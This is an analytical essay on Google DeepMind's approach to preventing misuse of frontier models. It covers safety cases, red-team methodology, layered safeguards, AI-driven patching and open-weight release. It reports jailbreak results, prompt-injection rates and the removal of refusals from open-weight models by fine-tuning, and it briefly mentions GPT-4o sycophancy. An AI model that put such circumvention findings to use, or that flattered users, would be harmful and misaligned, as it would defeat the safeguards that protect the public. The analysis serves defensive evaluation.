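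Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly disclose everything, but it wants policymakers to understand how much protection a company's measures provide. Its levels were meant to help with this by listing concrete measures for each one. Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not these lists, and gives only examples of what Level 2+ "may include", so outsiders have no fixed set of requirements to check. RAND warns against treating its lists as a complete standard, which gives Google some justification for adapting them.

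The lack of any known theft is only weak evidence that the defences work. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 from the advanced hacking groups it tracks. But national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and Google could have missed an intrusion.

Attestation could give customers direct evidence that their prompts reach an enclave running the expected code, but it would not show whether another copy of the weights exists on a less secure machine. An independent auditor, bound to secrecy, could look for such copies, inspect the access records and try to extract the weights.

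## Using AI to strengthen society's defences

Google relies partly on automated defences to limit the damage if a well-resourced state steals one of its cyber models. These defences are part of societal readiness, the part of the strategy meant to keep severe harm difficult even after some attackers get dangerous capabilities.

### Keeping attacks expensive

Shah and colleagues want the resources and skills needed for a severe attack to stay "relatively high" even when the attacker has AI. In the earlier example of a $100,000 cyber attack, a model made half of the work 90% cheaper and cut the total to $55,000. Defenders can make the rest of the attack harder even though they can't take the model away, for instance by dividing a network so that breaking into one computer doesn't give access to the others. If that adds $45,000 to the remaining stages, the attack costs $100,000 again.

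Capability tests can help defenders choose where to spend their money. Google DeepMind (2025) suggested focusing cyber tests on the bottlenecks in an attack, so that defenders know which stages to protect first.

The 2025 paper gives the subject less than a page, most of it a list of examples. For biology, it suggests detecting outbreaks early and building a private way for people to report infections nearby and track their own risk. For cyber defence, it suggests working with power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure to patch flaws, developing software that is harder to break into, and reducing false alarms from intrusion detectors. Against manipulation, it suggests tools that detect scams and misinformation, including "community notes for the entire internet", which would let readers add context to misleading claims anywhere online. The paper doesn't rank these ideas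 or estimate their cost. It also has no equivalent of a capability threshold for society's readiness, so Google can't use it to determine when society is prepared enough for a given model.

Samuel Albanie, a co-author who mainly worked on the paper's background assumptions, discussed the idea in Filan's July 2025 podcast interview, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. Filan thought AI safety researchers had perhaps underrated societal readiness. Albanie gave the example of cybersecurity, where developers can use models' growing ability to attack infrastructure to harden it instead. He said he wasn't well qualified to judge how vulnerable that infrastructure was overall. He agreed that using AI to make vaccines or protection against chemical weapons would also fit the idea.

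### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

To remove a software flaw, someone has to find it, confirm it is real and write a patch, and then every affected organisation has to install it. AI has most clearly sped up the first step, finding the flaw.

Google's vulnerability-hunting agent, Big Sleep, had found its first real-world vulnerability by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. Google also says the agent found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. In July 2026, Google tested Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. ThaiCERT (2026) reported that the model found 55 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 47 for the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A Google team also used the Cyber model to find two serious flaws within two hours, one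 in a public API and the other in a sensitive production service.

Google's security company Wiz has used Argon in Scan for Good, a programme that looks for dangerous exposures in critical public infrastructure and fixes them for free. Argon found a flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals worldwide. Help Net Security pointed out that Google neither named the software nor said whether anyone had patched it. So outsiders can't confirm the discovery or tell whether patients are any safer.

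All of these results come from Google. Better independent evidence comes from a November 2026 case involving an OpenAI model. Researchers at the security startup Calif used it to find Java4Shell, a critical flaw in the programming language Java. They needed an hour to find the flaw and two more to build a working exploit, and spent less than $200 on the model, according to ITPro's *Java4Shell*. The times and cost are Calif's own figures, but there is outside evidence for the flaw. Oracle, which owns Java, issued a fix, and researchers at another company, Blackpoint Cyber, reproduced attacks that crashed an application and extracted secrets from its memory.

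Confirming a flaw still takes expertise. Most of the model's early findings in Java were useless, and a Calif researcher had to keep prompting it for about 20 minutes before it flagged the real flaw, according to Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026).

Google introduced CodeMender in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. According to Chrome Unboxed, it works out the cause of a security flaw and writes a patch, which other AI agents check for mistakes before a person approves it. By October 2025, CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, according to Google DeepMind. Human approval is still useful because even Argon failed on about a third of the benchmark for fixing vulnerabilities, and AI reviewers may overlook the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the patch.

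Flynn claims that CodeMender with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber can produce a verified patch in minutes instead of weeks. Even if that is right, the whole process doesn't speed up by the same factor. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 30 | 1 |
| Confirm it | 5 | 1 |
| Write and test a patch | 15 | 1 |
| Install it on most systems | 60 | 60 |
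| Total | 110 | 63 |

Everything before installation becomes about 17 times faster, but the total time falls by only 43%. Google faces the same constraint in its own patching. Google Cloud advises security teams to budget for engineers' hours as well as computing power, and to make smaller updates with careful rollout plans.

### Why installation is slow

Oracle released the Java fix on November 17 in an update that repaired 655 vulnerabilities across its products. Other companies that distribute their own versions of Java had to release their own fixes. Amazon did so quickly, but Red Hat was still working on its patches when Mahadik wrote *Why a new security flaw in Java has triggered urgent security advisories*. Every organisation that uses Java then had to find and update its affected copies. Calif held back its most dangerous exploits to give them time to do this, but its chief executive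 warned that unpatched systems would remain at risk for another five to ten years.

Suppose a million systems have a flaw, and each month 20% of those still unpatched install the fix. The number left after t months is:

U = 1,000,000 × 0.8ᵗ

About 69,000 systems would still be vulnerable after a year and 4,700 after two years. An attacker who can search for them automatically may need to find only one that belongs to a power company.

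Hospitals show why the remaining systems take so long to patch. Installing a patch can temporarily take a system offline, even though patients may need it at any hour. Hospitals also run old devices and equipment from many manufacturers, so a patch that works in one place may cause problems in another. According to TechTarget's *Georgia Tech builds network sandbox to test hospital cyber defenses*, researchers are building an imitation hospital network where staff can test patches safely. The project has up to $12 million in government funding and should take about three years.

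Some of the delay is a choice. Jefferson Health, a hospital group in Philadelphia, has told its departments to expect same-day patching, according to its chief information officer in the Becker's Hospital Review article *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*. A hospital can patch the same day only if it has spare systems or can keep working during an interruption. AI could help predict which updates will cause problems, but someone still has to decide when a ward can do without its computers.

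Google is using Argon to rewrite older code in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, which would leave fewer flaws to patch. The model has replaced 32,000 lines in a video decoder, and Google says the result runs 2.7 times faster than an earlier Rust version and produces identical output. A rewrite of more than 800,000 lines for the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system was still being audited and tested in October. In November 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced AlphaProof Code, a system for verifying complex software. Verification usually means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, which can rule out a whole class of flaws if the specification is right.

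### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Shah and colleagues hope to use the same capabilities that create the danger to shift the balance towards defence. In cybersecurity, defenders have some natural advantages. They can examine their own source code before releasing it, and they can copy a fix to every machine with almost no effort. Repairing a flaw also stops all attackers from using it.

An attacker, however, may need only one flaw that the defenders missed. Suppose defenders have fixed a share f of the flaws that a model could find, and an attacker with a similar model finds k flaws at random. The chance that the defenders have already fixed all of them is about:

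P = fᵏ

If defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws and an attacker finds ten, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the ten still works. If defenders have fixed 99%, that chance falls to about 10%. Fixing the last few flaws therefore matters a great deal, and developers create new ones whenever they add code.

Google's V8 test gives some reason for optimism. Of the 55 vulnerabilities that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found, 45 (82%) were also found by at least one other model, according to figures in Quartz (2026). Defenders who fix the flaws their own model finds may therefore remove many of those an attacker's model would find. But one of the other models was the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google built the cyber version on, so an attacker's unrelated model might find more flaws that Google's missed.

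Attackers can also use defensive tools directly, because defensive and offensive work overlap so much, as OpenAI acknowledges. The company says GPT-6 Cyber, the model Calif used, found 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for almost 950 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers.

Popa and Flynn (2026) concede that AI agents are becoming able to find vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them. If nothing else changes, better tools for finding vulnerabilities could therefore help attackers more than defenders, even if both use them. AI can also help attackers turn a newly released patch into an exploit before everyone has updated.

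Some defences do not have this problem. An attacker gains very little when a program is rewritten in a safer language or an intrusion detector raises fewer false alarms. Developers can favour such defences when they decide what to build. Finding flaws is still necessary, because society depends on a vast amount of old code that nobody will rewrite soon.

### How long a head start lasts

Google's Fairwind Program is meant to give defenders a head start over attackers. Anthropic has a similar initiative called Project Glasswing, which gave technology companies and the bank JPMorgan Chase early access to its Mythos model, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

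For the head start to protect a system fully, it has to last at least as long as the whole process of removing a flaw:

H ≥ T_find + T_confirm + T_patch + T_install

Here H is the time before attackers get a comparable capability. In the table above, the right-hand side is 63 days with AI. Argon reached paying customers about two weeks after its restricted launch. That would have been enough time for the search and the patch, but for little of the installation. If 20% of the remaining unpatched systems install a patch each month, about 11% are patched after two weeks and 93% after a year.

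Two weeks is the most pessimistic measure of defenders' head start, because the public version of Argon has guardrails. The head start lasts until an attacker gets past them, steals the weights or obtains an equally capable model elsewhere. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report by the American think tank CSIS, says that by most assessments China either has comparable cyber capabilities already or will develop them in slightly less than a year. If the longer estimate is right, defenders have time to protect most well-run systems, but not systems that stay unpatched for five to ten years.

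Some attackers are already using AI to develop exploits. Google found one who planned to use an exploit in a wide-scale attack, and believes that its discovery "may have prevented that from happening". *Google Cloud sets out AI security plan with Gemini & Wiz* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google has called this the first known zero-day exploit built entirely with AI. A zero-day exploit targets a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This case shows that defenders are no longer the only ones using AI for this kind of work, but not that criminals have anything as capable as Argon.

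A head start also helps only if it reaches the people who have to act. Sha Edathumparampil, an executive at the hospital group Baptist Health South Florida, complained to Becker's Hospital Review that healthcare appeared to be missing from Glasswing's partners. Fairwind makes early access for hospitals a priority, but a hospital that has it may still find a flaw in a product it bought and have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

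Scott Dresen, who runs security at the Michigan hospital group Corewell Health, assumes that everyone will eventually have these capabilities. He plans to withstand and recover from fast, automated attacks as well as prevent them. A hospital that can restore its records from an isolated backup has some protection however short defenders' head start is.

### Detecting outbreaks

Defence is much harder in biology than in software. A software company can patch a million machines overnight, but protecting a million people with a vaccine means developing and testing it, then making and giving each person a dose. A contagious disease keeps spreading in the meantime. AI may speed up development, but factories and clinics still limit how quickly people get protection.

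Shah and colleagues therefore emphasise early warning. One of their examples is EPIWATCH, an Australian system that uses AI to search news reports and other open sources for signs of an outbreak. The other is metagenomic sequencing of wastewater. Instead of testing sewage for one known virus, a laboratory reads fragments of all the genetic material in it and looks for any that become steadily more common. In the early stage of an epidemic, the number of copies grows roughly exponentially:

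N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

N₀ is the starting number, t is the time since the start and d is the doubling time. A fragment that appears 3, 6, 12 and 24 times in four weekly samples has a doubling time of one week. Software can flag this growth even if the fragment comes from an unknown organism, which is especially useful against an engineered disease. Harmless microbes can also multiply for a while, so experts have to investigate each alarm.

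By the same formula, if infections double every four days, a warning 12 days earlier means one-eighth as many infections when the response begins, for example 1,000 instead of 8,000. The advantage disappears if the authorities spend those 12 days deciding what to do. Wastewater monitoring can detect a disease only after people have caught it, and a growth signal doesn't help against a poison that doesn't spread.

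The paper gives no detection times or error rates for either method, so the evidence that AI can strengthen defences is currently much better for software than for biology. Because attackers also have the advantage in biology, Google has more reason to rely on refusals, monitoring and restricted access there, and less reason to expect society to cope if these safeguards fail.

### Watermarks, scams and public awareness

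SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermarking system, marks AI-generated content so that software can recognise it later. For text, it slightly changes how a model chooses its words. In simplified form, a secret key gives each possible next token a score of 0 or 1, and the model favours tokens that score 1. Ordinary text should average about 0.5. If a text of n tokens has an average score of ḡ, the detector can calculate how unusual that is:

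z = (ḡ − 0.5)√n / 0.5

Suppose watermarked text averages 0.55. A 100-token message would then have a z of 1, which about one in six ordinary messages would reach by chance. A 1,600-token article would have a z of 4, which only about one in 30,000 ordinary articles would reach. This kind of watermark is therefore much more reliable in a long article than in a short scam message.

In a trial published in 2024, Google DeepMind compared user ratings across nearly 20 million Gemini answers and found no significant loss of quality from the watermark. This removed one obstacle to using watermarks widely, but the trial didn't test whether they protect anyone from manipulation. Editing can weaken a watermark, and a scammer can use a model that doesn't add one. Even a perfect detector could show only where a text came from, not whether it is true.

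Detecting the scam itself avoids some of these problems, since it doesn't matter which model wrote the message. In October 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it was working with Singapore's government on a model fine-tuned to detect scams.

People can also learn to protect themselves by using AI. Filan suggested to Albanie that public releases have probably contributed the most to readiness so far, because they show people what the technology can do. Albanie agreed that they were among the most effective contributions, though he saw trade-offs and wasn't sure that they fit the paper's idea of societal readiness. Someone who has heard an AI imitate a familiar voice may be more suspicious when a relative calls to ask for money. A restricted launch like Argon's delays this learning, because at first most people know only what Google tells them about the model.

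## Testing the safeguards and arguing that they suffice

Before Google opened Argon to paying customers, it had to decide whether the model's safeguards were good enough. Shah and colleagues want a developer to explain in a safety case why its safeguards are sufficient, then have a red team look for flaws in the argument.

### What a safety case has to show

Following a UK Ministry of Defence standard, Shah and colleagues define a safety case as a compelling, comprehensible and valid argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

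The last condition matters for Argon because Google offers two versions. An argument based on the cyber guardrails could justify the public version, but not the one for trusted defenders, which has no such guardrails. The argument for that version has to be based on vetting and the rules for using the accounts. If Google later let customers fine-tune Argon, it would need another argument.

The paper describes two kinds of safety case. For an early model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inability safety case might go like this:

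1. To cause a particular severe harm with the model's help, an attacker needs the model to have a certain capability.
2. A model with that capability would do well on a set of proxy tasks.
3. The model did badly on those tasks, although the testers tried hard to bring out its full ability.
4. The model therefore can't give an attacker the help they need.

When a later model does well on the tasks, step 3 is false and the conclusion no longer follows. The developer then needs a mitigation-based safety case, which the paper also calls a control safety case:

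1. The model may have the dangerous capability.
2. An attacker can reach it only by sending requests, by fine-tuning the model through the developer's service, or by getting hold of the weights.
3. Safeguards on each of these routes keep attackers from getting enough help to cause severe harm.
4. The remaining risk is tolerable.

A case based on mitigations is harder to defend than one based on inability. A model that lacks a skill lacks it for every user, including someone who steals the model, so an inability case doesn't depend on anyone's security. A mitigation-based case has to hold on every route to misuse, against people who will look for the weakest one. A new jailbreak can also refute it, even if the model hasn't changed since its release. Shah and colleagues therefore want developers to reassess their safeguards periodically.

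A developer can change its argument for some kinds of harm without changing it for others. Despite its doubts about Argon's cyber and biological abilities, Google could still make an inability case for, say, nuclear weapons if its tests supported one.

### The four steps of a red-team test

A red-team test starts from the safety case. Shah and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The developer writes out in detail why its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.
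2. The testers identify key assumptions behind this argument.
3. They look for cases in which an assumption fails.
4. If they find any, the developer decides whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need more work.

The paper gives the example of assuming that the developer's classifiers detect when a user asks about a particular stage of making a biological weapon. Testers try to get help with that stage without setting off the classifiers. If they succeed but the model's answers leave out something essential, the developer might conclude that the argument still holds, because it relied on the classifiers and the refusals together. If the answers are complete, the argument has lost part of its support, and the developer has to repair the classifiers or find another defence.

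Starting from assumptions gives the testers a definite target. A team that just tries to make a model misbehave will usually find something, and may spend weeks on failures that have little to do with severe harm. But the testers may overlook an assumption nobody wrote down, for instance that an attacker won't use several companies' models together.

Testers can write attacks and judge the answers by hand, use a language model to produce large numbers of test cases, or use software to search for weaknesses automatically. They may also concentrate on one safeguard. Human experts can better judge whether an answer would help an attacker, while automated tests can cover far more requests.

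### Making up for an attacker's greater effort

Shah and colleagues call it naive to conclude that nobody else can misuse a model just because the company's own testers couldn't, since an attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did.

Some arithmetic shows how little a clean result can prove. Suppose the testers make 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be about 0.3%, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of 1,000 failures in a row:

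(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At the same rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers could therefore run a careful test and still approve a model whose safeguards a patient attacker would almost certainly defeat.

Shah and colleagues suggest giving the testers advantages that a real attacker would lack. The developer can tell them exactly how the safeguards work. It can also loosen the safeguards, for example by making a classifier block only the most obviously harmful requests. If that makes every attempt ten times as likely to succeed, 1,000 failed attempts provide about as much evidence as 10,000 at the normal setting. But the developer has to estimate the factor of ten, and a loosened classifier may not fail on the same requests as the real one.

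The paper also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards. Someone who designed a filter to stop certain attacks will tend to test it with those attacks. A separate internal team or an outside partner is less likely to share the designer's blind spots. Outside partners have the further advantage that their jobs don't depend on the launch.

### How Google tested Argon's safeguards

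Google DeepMind devotes about eight of the 217 pages in its Argon report to tests of the misuse safeguards, and 34 to whether the model is dangerous enough to need them. It divides the safeguard tests into coverage and adversarial robustness.

In this kind of testing, coverage usually means how many of the dangerous subjects the safeguards block when nobody is trying to get around them, and adversarial robustness means how well they hold up against someone who is trying. A safeguard can do well on one and badly on the other. If a classifier recognises every dangerous subject except one, an amateur can ask about that subject openly. A classifier that recognises them all but is easy to fool will stop the amateur but not an experienced attacker.

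Google tested the safeguards' coverage for cyber attacks and all CBRN weapons, and their robustness for cyber attacks and chemical and biological harm. The chapter has no such tests for harmful manipulation. This is consistent with the test-first rule, since Google said it could not rule out that Argon was approaching certain levels, and manipulation was not one of them.

The results Google has publicised, such as Argon blocking more CBRN prompts, are mostly about coverage. They don't show how the model would fare against someone determined to get an answer.

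Google has been less informative about robustness. Zvi reports that in Argon's short model card, Google says its red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", and he writes that this wording does not make him feel great. The phrase probably covers Google's ordinary content policies as well as severe misuse, and Google chose the thresholds itself. A pass would be more convincing if readers knew how long the testers had tried and what result would have delayed the launch.

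On a related problem, Punto Informatico reports that in Google's tests, Argon followed malicious instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails 0.7% of the time. That rate is low for a single attempt, but if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The figure also doesn't apply to misuse, where the attacker is the user and can keep adjusting the request after each answer.

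Google DeepMind assesses the severity of jailbreaks as well as the model's robustness to them. Severity matters because two jailbreaks that work equally often can differ greatly in the harm they allow. One might produce a vague answer to a single question that any textbook covers, while another might unlock detailed help on every dangerous subject, in a form that a beginner could copy. A company that counted only successful jailbreaks would treat the two alike, and might spend its time fixing the harmless one.

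However, grading severity requires expert judgement about how much an answer would help an attacker. As with the capability thresholds, a company that wants to launch has a reason to grade leniently. Outside testers could check the grades. The Argon report has a section on independent testing in each of its three chapters on misuse capabilities, but no section with that title in the chapter on safeguards. This makes it easier to find independent evidence in the report about whether Argon is dangerous than about whether its safeguards work.

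### The case that safeguards fail against skilled attackers

The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The institute's red team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Another chatbot, which the newspaper did not name for safety reasons, at first refused to explain how to make a deadly biological weapon but gave detailed instructions after thousands of automated attempts.

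Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes an earlier and larger set of results. The institute had tested 22 models, whose names it withheld, with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. It found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model was vulnerable.

If each of those behaviours came from a separate attempt, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success. But an average over 22 models may combine some that failed constantly with others that rarely did, so the figure doesn't describe any particular model.

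Some safeguards barely slow an attacker down. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Attackers with little skill got past its safeguards in 98–100% of attempts, on subjects that included CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and terrorism. A jailbreak already published for the previous model worked on the new one unchanged.

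Adding more safeguards does not guarantee success either, since O'Brien and colleagues' strongest attack got past even their best combination.

None of these tests shows how Argon would perform. The institute's finding about Gemini is general, and Google has added safeguards for Argon. But when a capable team finds gaps in every model it examines, it is sensible to start by assuming that Argon has some too. Google's safety case should then address how much effort it takes to find them and how much harm they allow.

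### The reply that effort deters

Shah and colleagues aim only to make it "difficult or unappealing" for attackers to reach dangerous capabilities.

By this standard, the same test results look better. An amateur could defeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards almost every time, while a government team of specialists needed about six hours to get hacking advice from ChatGPT. The teams asked different questions and used different methods, so the comparison doesn't give an exact ratio. Still, it suggests that good safeguards can make misuse require skill.

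That should discourage a lot of people. Many would-be attackers lack the necessary skill, and some will give up or make a mistake. Those who persist risk detection, since a customer who sends thousands of questions about weapons gives Google thousands of chances to notice. The CBRN threshold is about people with low to medium resources, who are the most likely to be put off by six hours of specialist work, whereas a state-backed hacking group can easily do that much.

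Once someone publishes a jailbreak, everyone else can use it without having to find one themselves, as the DeepSeek case shows. The effort of finding a jailbreak therefore deters misuse only as long as working jailbreaks stay secret or the developer fixes them quickly. A company that keeps its model behind an API has an advantage because it can change the safeguards for all users at once.

The AI Security Institute helps with this by telling developers what it finds. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told the newspaper that the companies try to fix the problems and report back. After a fix, a safeguard that took testers six hours to break may take longer.

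### Layers of defence and repeated attempts

The number of attempts matters as much as the quality of the layers. In this illustration with invented numbers, every attempt has to get past three safeguards: the model's refusals, a probe and a language model that checks the conversation. Each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of attempts get past all three, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is:

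1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

Three layers that together stop 99.9% of attempts are more likely than not to fail against one person who keeps trying.

Shared weaknesses make this much worse. Suppose that one attempt in 100 exploits a flaw that all three safeguards share, and that the safeguards are otherwise independent. Each still misses 10% of attacks overall, so testing them separately would give the same results as before. But about 1.1% of attempts now get through all three, more than ten times as many as without the shared flaw.

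| Number of attempts | Independent misses | 1% of attempts exploit a shared flaw | All three miss the same attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 66% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With the shared flaw, 100 attempts are about as dangerous as 1,000 were without it. Such flaws can easily arise if a developer trains several safeguards on the same examples or builds them from the same underlying model. Red teamers have to attack the whole system to find these flaws, because multiplying the results of separate tests assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is what the red teamers need to check.

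Real attempts aren't fully independent either. The 63% figure is too high for a beginner who keeps rewording the same bad idea and may fail 1,000 times, and too low for an expert who learns from each failure and may need far fewer attempts.

Account bans help because they limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and b the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. The chance of a success before the ban is:

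P(success before ban) = p / (p + (1 − p)b)

With p at 0.1% and b at 5%, an account lasts about 20 attempts and has a 2% chance of success. The attacker would need about 50 accounts to get back to 63%. These would cost about $1,000 at $20 each, the monthly price of the cheaper Argon subscription. If half of all failed attempts led to a ban, the attacker would need about 500 accounts and $10,000.

The cost alone might not stop a serious attacker, but it is difficult to open hundreds of accounts without revealing that they belong to one person. Opening that many accounts also gives Google more evidence than 1,000 attempts from one account would.

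Bans are less effective if the layers share a flaw. If 1.1% of attempts get through and each failure carries a 5% chance of a ban, one account has an 18% chance of succeeding before being banned. Five accounts, costing $100, would raise that to 63%. A ban also comes too late if the first successful answer gives the attacker everything they need, which is more likely with a short piece of biological information than with a long cyber operation.

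### From test results to a measure of risk

Even if red teamers knew exactly how often attacks succeed, they wouldn't know how much risk the model adds. A simple estimate of that risk would be:

expected severe incidents per year = A × s × h

- **A** is the number of people who seriously try to misuse the model in a year.
- **s** is the chance that each of them gets dangerous help from it.
- **h** is the chance that this help leads to severe harm that would not have happened otherwise.

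Red teaming provides evidence only about s. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people a year make a serious attempt and each has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards. On average, one person a year gets dangerous help. The model then adds a severe incident every ten years if h is 1 in 10, but only every 10,000 years if h is 1 in 10,000. Google could halve the risk by halving s, but without knowing h, it still wouldn't know whether the remaining risk was tolerable.

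The other two numbers are hard to determine because attackers don't identify themselves and nobody can measure h by experiment. Threat modelling and uplift trials give rough estimates, but the trial of novices in a laboratory had so few successes that its results fit a wide range of values.

People also disagree about the tests. Shah and colleagues note that organisations define red teaming differently and dispute who should be on the team, how harmful an answer must be to count as a failure, and how the results should affect decisions. Governments don't use a common method either. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted their models to the UK institute but objected that its tests were inconsistent with those of its American counterpart. Some people conclude that such tests can't establish whether a model is safe or unsafe.

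The Framework nevertheless requires Google DeepMind to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. Shah and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely largely on qualitative evidence, and describe AI safety cases as extremely immature compared with those in other industries. They write that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. They say the methods for turning test results into a number that would clearly justify a release are still "underdeveloped".

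## What the strategy implies for open-weight models

Google keeps Gemini's weights secret but publishes those of its smaller Gemma models. Anyone can download an open-weight model like Gemma, run it on their own computer and modify it. Shah and colleagues mention open release only in passing in their chapter on misuse, so the strategy's implications for these models are inferred from how each safeguard works.

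### What survives a download

| Safeguard | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Anyone can train the refusals away |
| Capability suppression | It helps to the extent that restoring the capability is expensive |
| Monitoring | It ends, because the model no longer runs on the developer's computers |
| Vetted access | It ends, because anyone can get a copy |
| Weight security | It has nothing left to protect |
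| Societal readiness | It remains, because it doesn't depend on controlling the model |

People already commonly remove refusals from open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer can publish a content filter alongside the model, which is useful to a company building an honest product, but an attacker will leave it out.

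Suppression is the only safeguard inside the model that might hold. Researchers who invent a tamper-resistant training method often report that it withstands thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attack these methods, even the best last only several hundred steps. Filtering the training data does better, but even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether having to find suitable data for fine-tuning would hinder attackers much.

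If one person spends $100,000 restoring a capability and publishes the result, everyone else gets it for free.

Filtering can also fail. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that it was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Even a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can look it up if the user gives it a search tool, with no refusals or monitoring to stop it. Human experts search their own subject better than novices do, so a model without this knowledge may also be worse at searching for it, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

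Nothing fully replaces monitoring. Developers can watermark the weights, and researchers can use statistical tests to check whether one model descends from another. These methods help people study how a model spreads, but they don't reveal what someone asks a private copy. Websites that host models can take down harmful versions, though they struggle to find them reliably.

### Why release has to rest on inability

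After an open release, attackers have the weights, so a mitigation-based safety case can rely only on suppression and society's defences. The developer therefore has to rely almost entirely on an inability safety case, which must hold even after attackers have modified the model.

Capability tests for an open-weight model have to cover more than the version the developer ships. Testers also need to fine-tune a copy to comply with harmful requests, train it on relevant material, give it tools, and then measure what it can do. If the developer has suppressed a capability, the same test shows how easily an attacker could bring it back.

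The developer also can't correct a mistake in copies people have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found it excessively sycophantic. It could not have rolled back downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Gemma had passed a billion downloads in August 2026.

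A simple estimate shows why this calls for a wider safety margin:

expected harm = p × h × D

Expected harm is p × h × D, where p is the chance that the tests missed a dangerous capability, h is the expected harm per year while attackers can use it, and D is the number of years they can do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 2% and h is the same for a closed model and an open one. The closed model's developer finds and fixes the problem after three months, so D is 0.25. The open model stays useful to attackers for five years, so its expected harm is 20 times as high. To match the closed model's expected harm, the open model's developer would have to reduce p to 0.1%.

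The estimate assumes that h is the same for both models, which probably favours the open one, since a developer can't cut off an abusive user who runs the model on their own computer. But D is limited, because an old model adds little danger once better ones are freely available or society has learned to defend itself.

The margin also has to cover later improvements in elicitation. If better tools or prompts make a closed model more capable, the developer can test it again and tighten the safeguards. With an open model, the developer has to allow for years of such gains in advance. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 80 and new techniques add 8 points a year for three years. The model can then score at most 56 at release, even if the testers drew out everything it could do at the time.

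Developers can learn more about a model before they release its weights, which they can't undo. They might first offer the model to a small group, or let customers fine-tune it on the developer's computers and monitor what they do with it. Casper and colleagues also discuss split deployment, in which users run part of the model and the developer keeps the rest. This preserves some control, but the two parts have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

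### What Google has published about Gemma

Google recognised most of these problems when it released the first Gemma models. In *Gemma* (2024), it conceded that it could not prevent people from fine-tuning the models for malicious purposes, though its terms of use prohibited harmful uses. It called the release irreversible and said it might explore extended testing or staggered releases as capabilities advanced.

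*Gemma 2* (2024) reports detailed results on the next generation's dangerous capabilities. The largest model solved 34 of 76 public hacking challenges, compared with 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Gemma model solved one of 13 challenges in Google's own, harder set and none of 13 in a third set. On ten tasks testing whether it could copy itself to other machines and acquire resources, it reached 22 of 45 milestones but completed none of the tasks. Its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was low. In experiments with human participants, it was about as persuasive as the Gemini models of the time.

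These results supported an inability case, but a weaker one because Google tested its own instruction-tuned versions, which it had trained to avoid harmful answers. An attacker could fine-tune the model to be more helpful with an attack.

According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google again used multiple-choice questions to test what the next generation of models knew about these weapons, and judged their knowledge to be low.

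Google launched Gemma 4 in April 2026 and added a 12-billion-parameter model in June, which Lacombe and Martins (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, presented as a way to bring strong performance to a laptop. The largest model in the family has 31 billion parameters. It is far more capable than its predecessor, according to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026):

| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
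|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4% | 84.3% |
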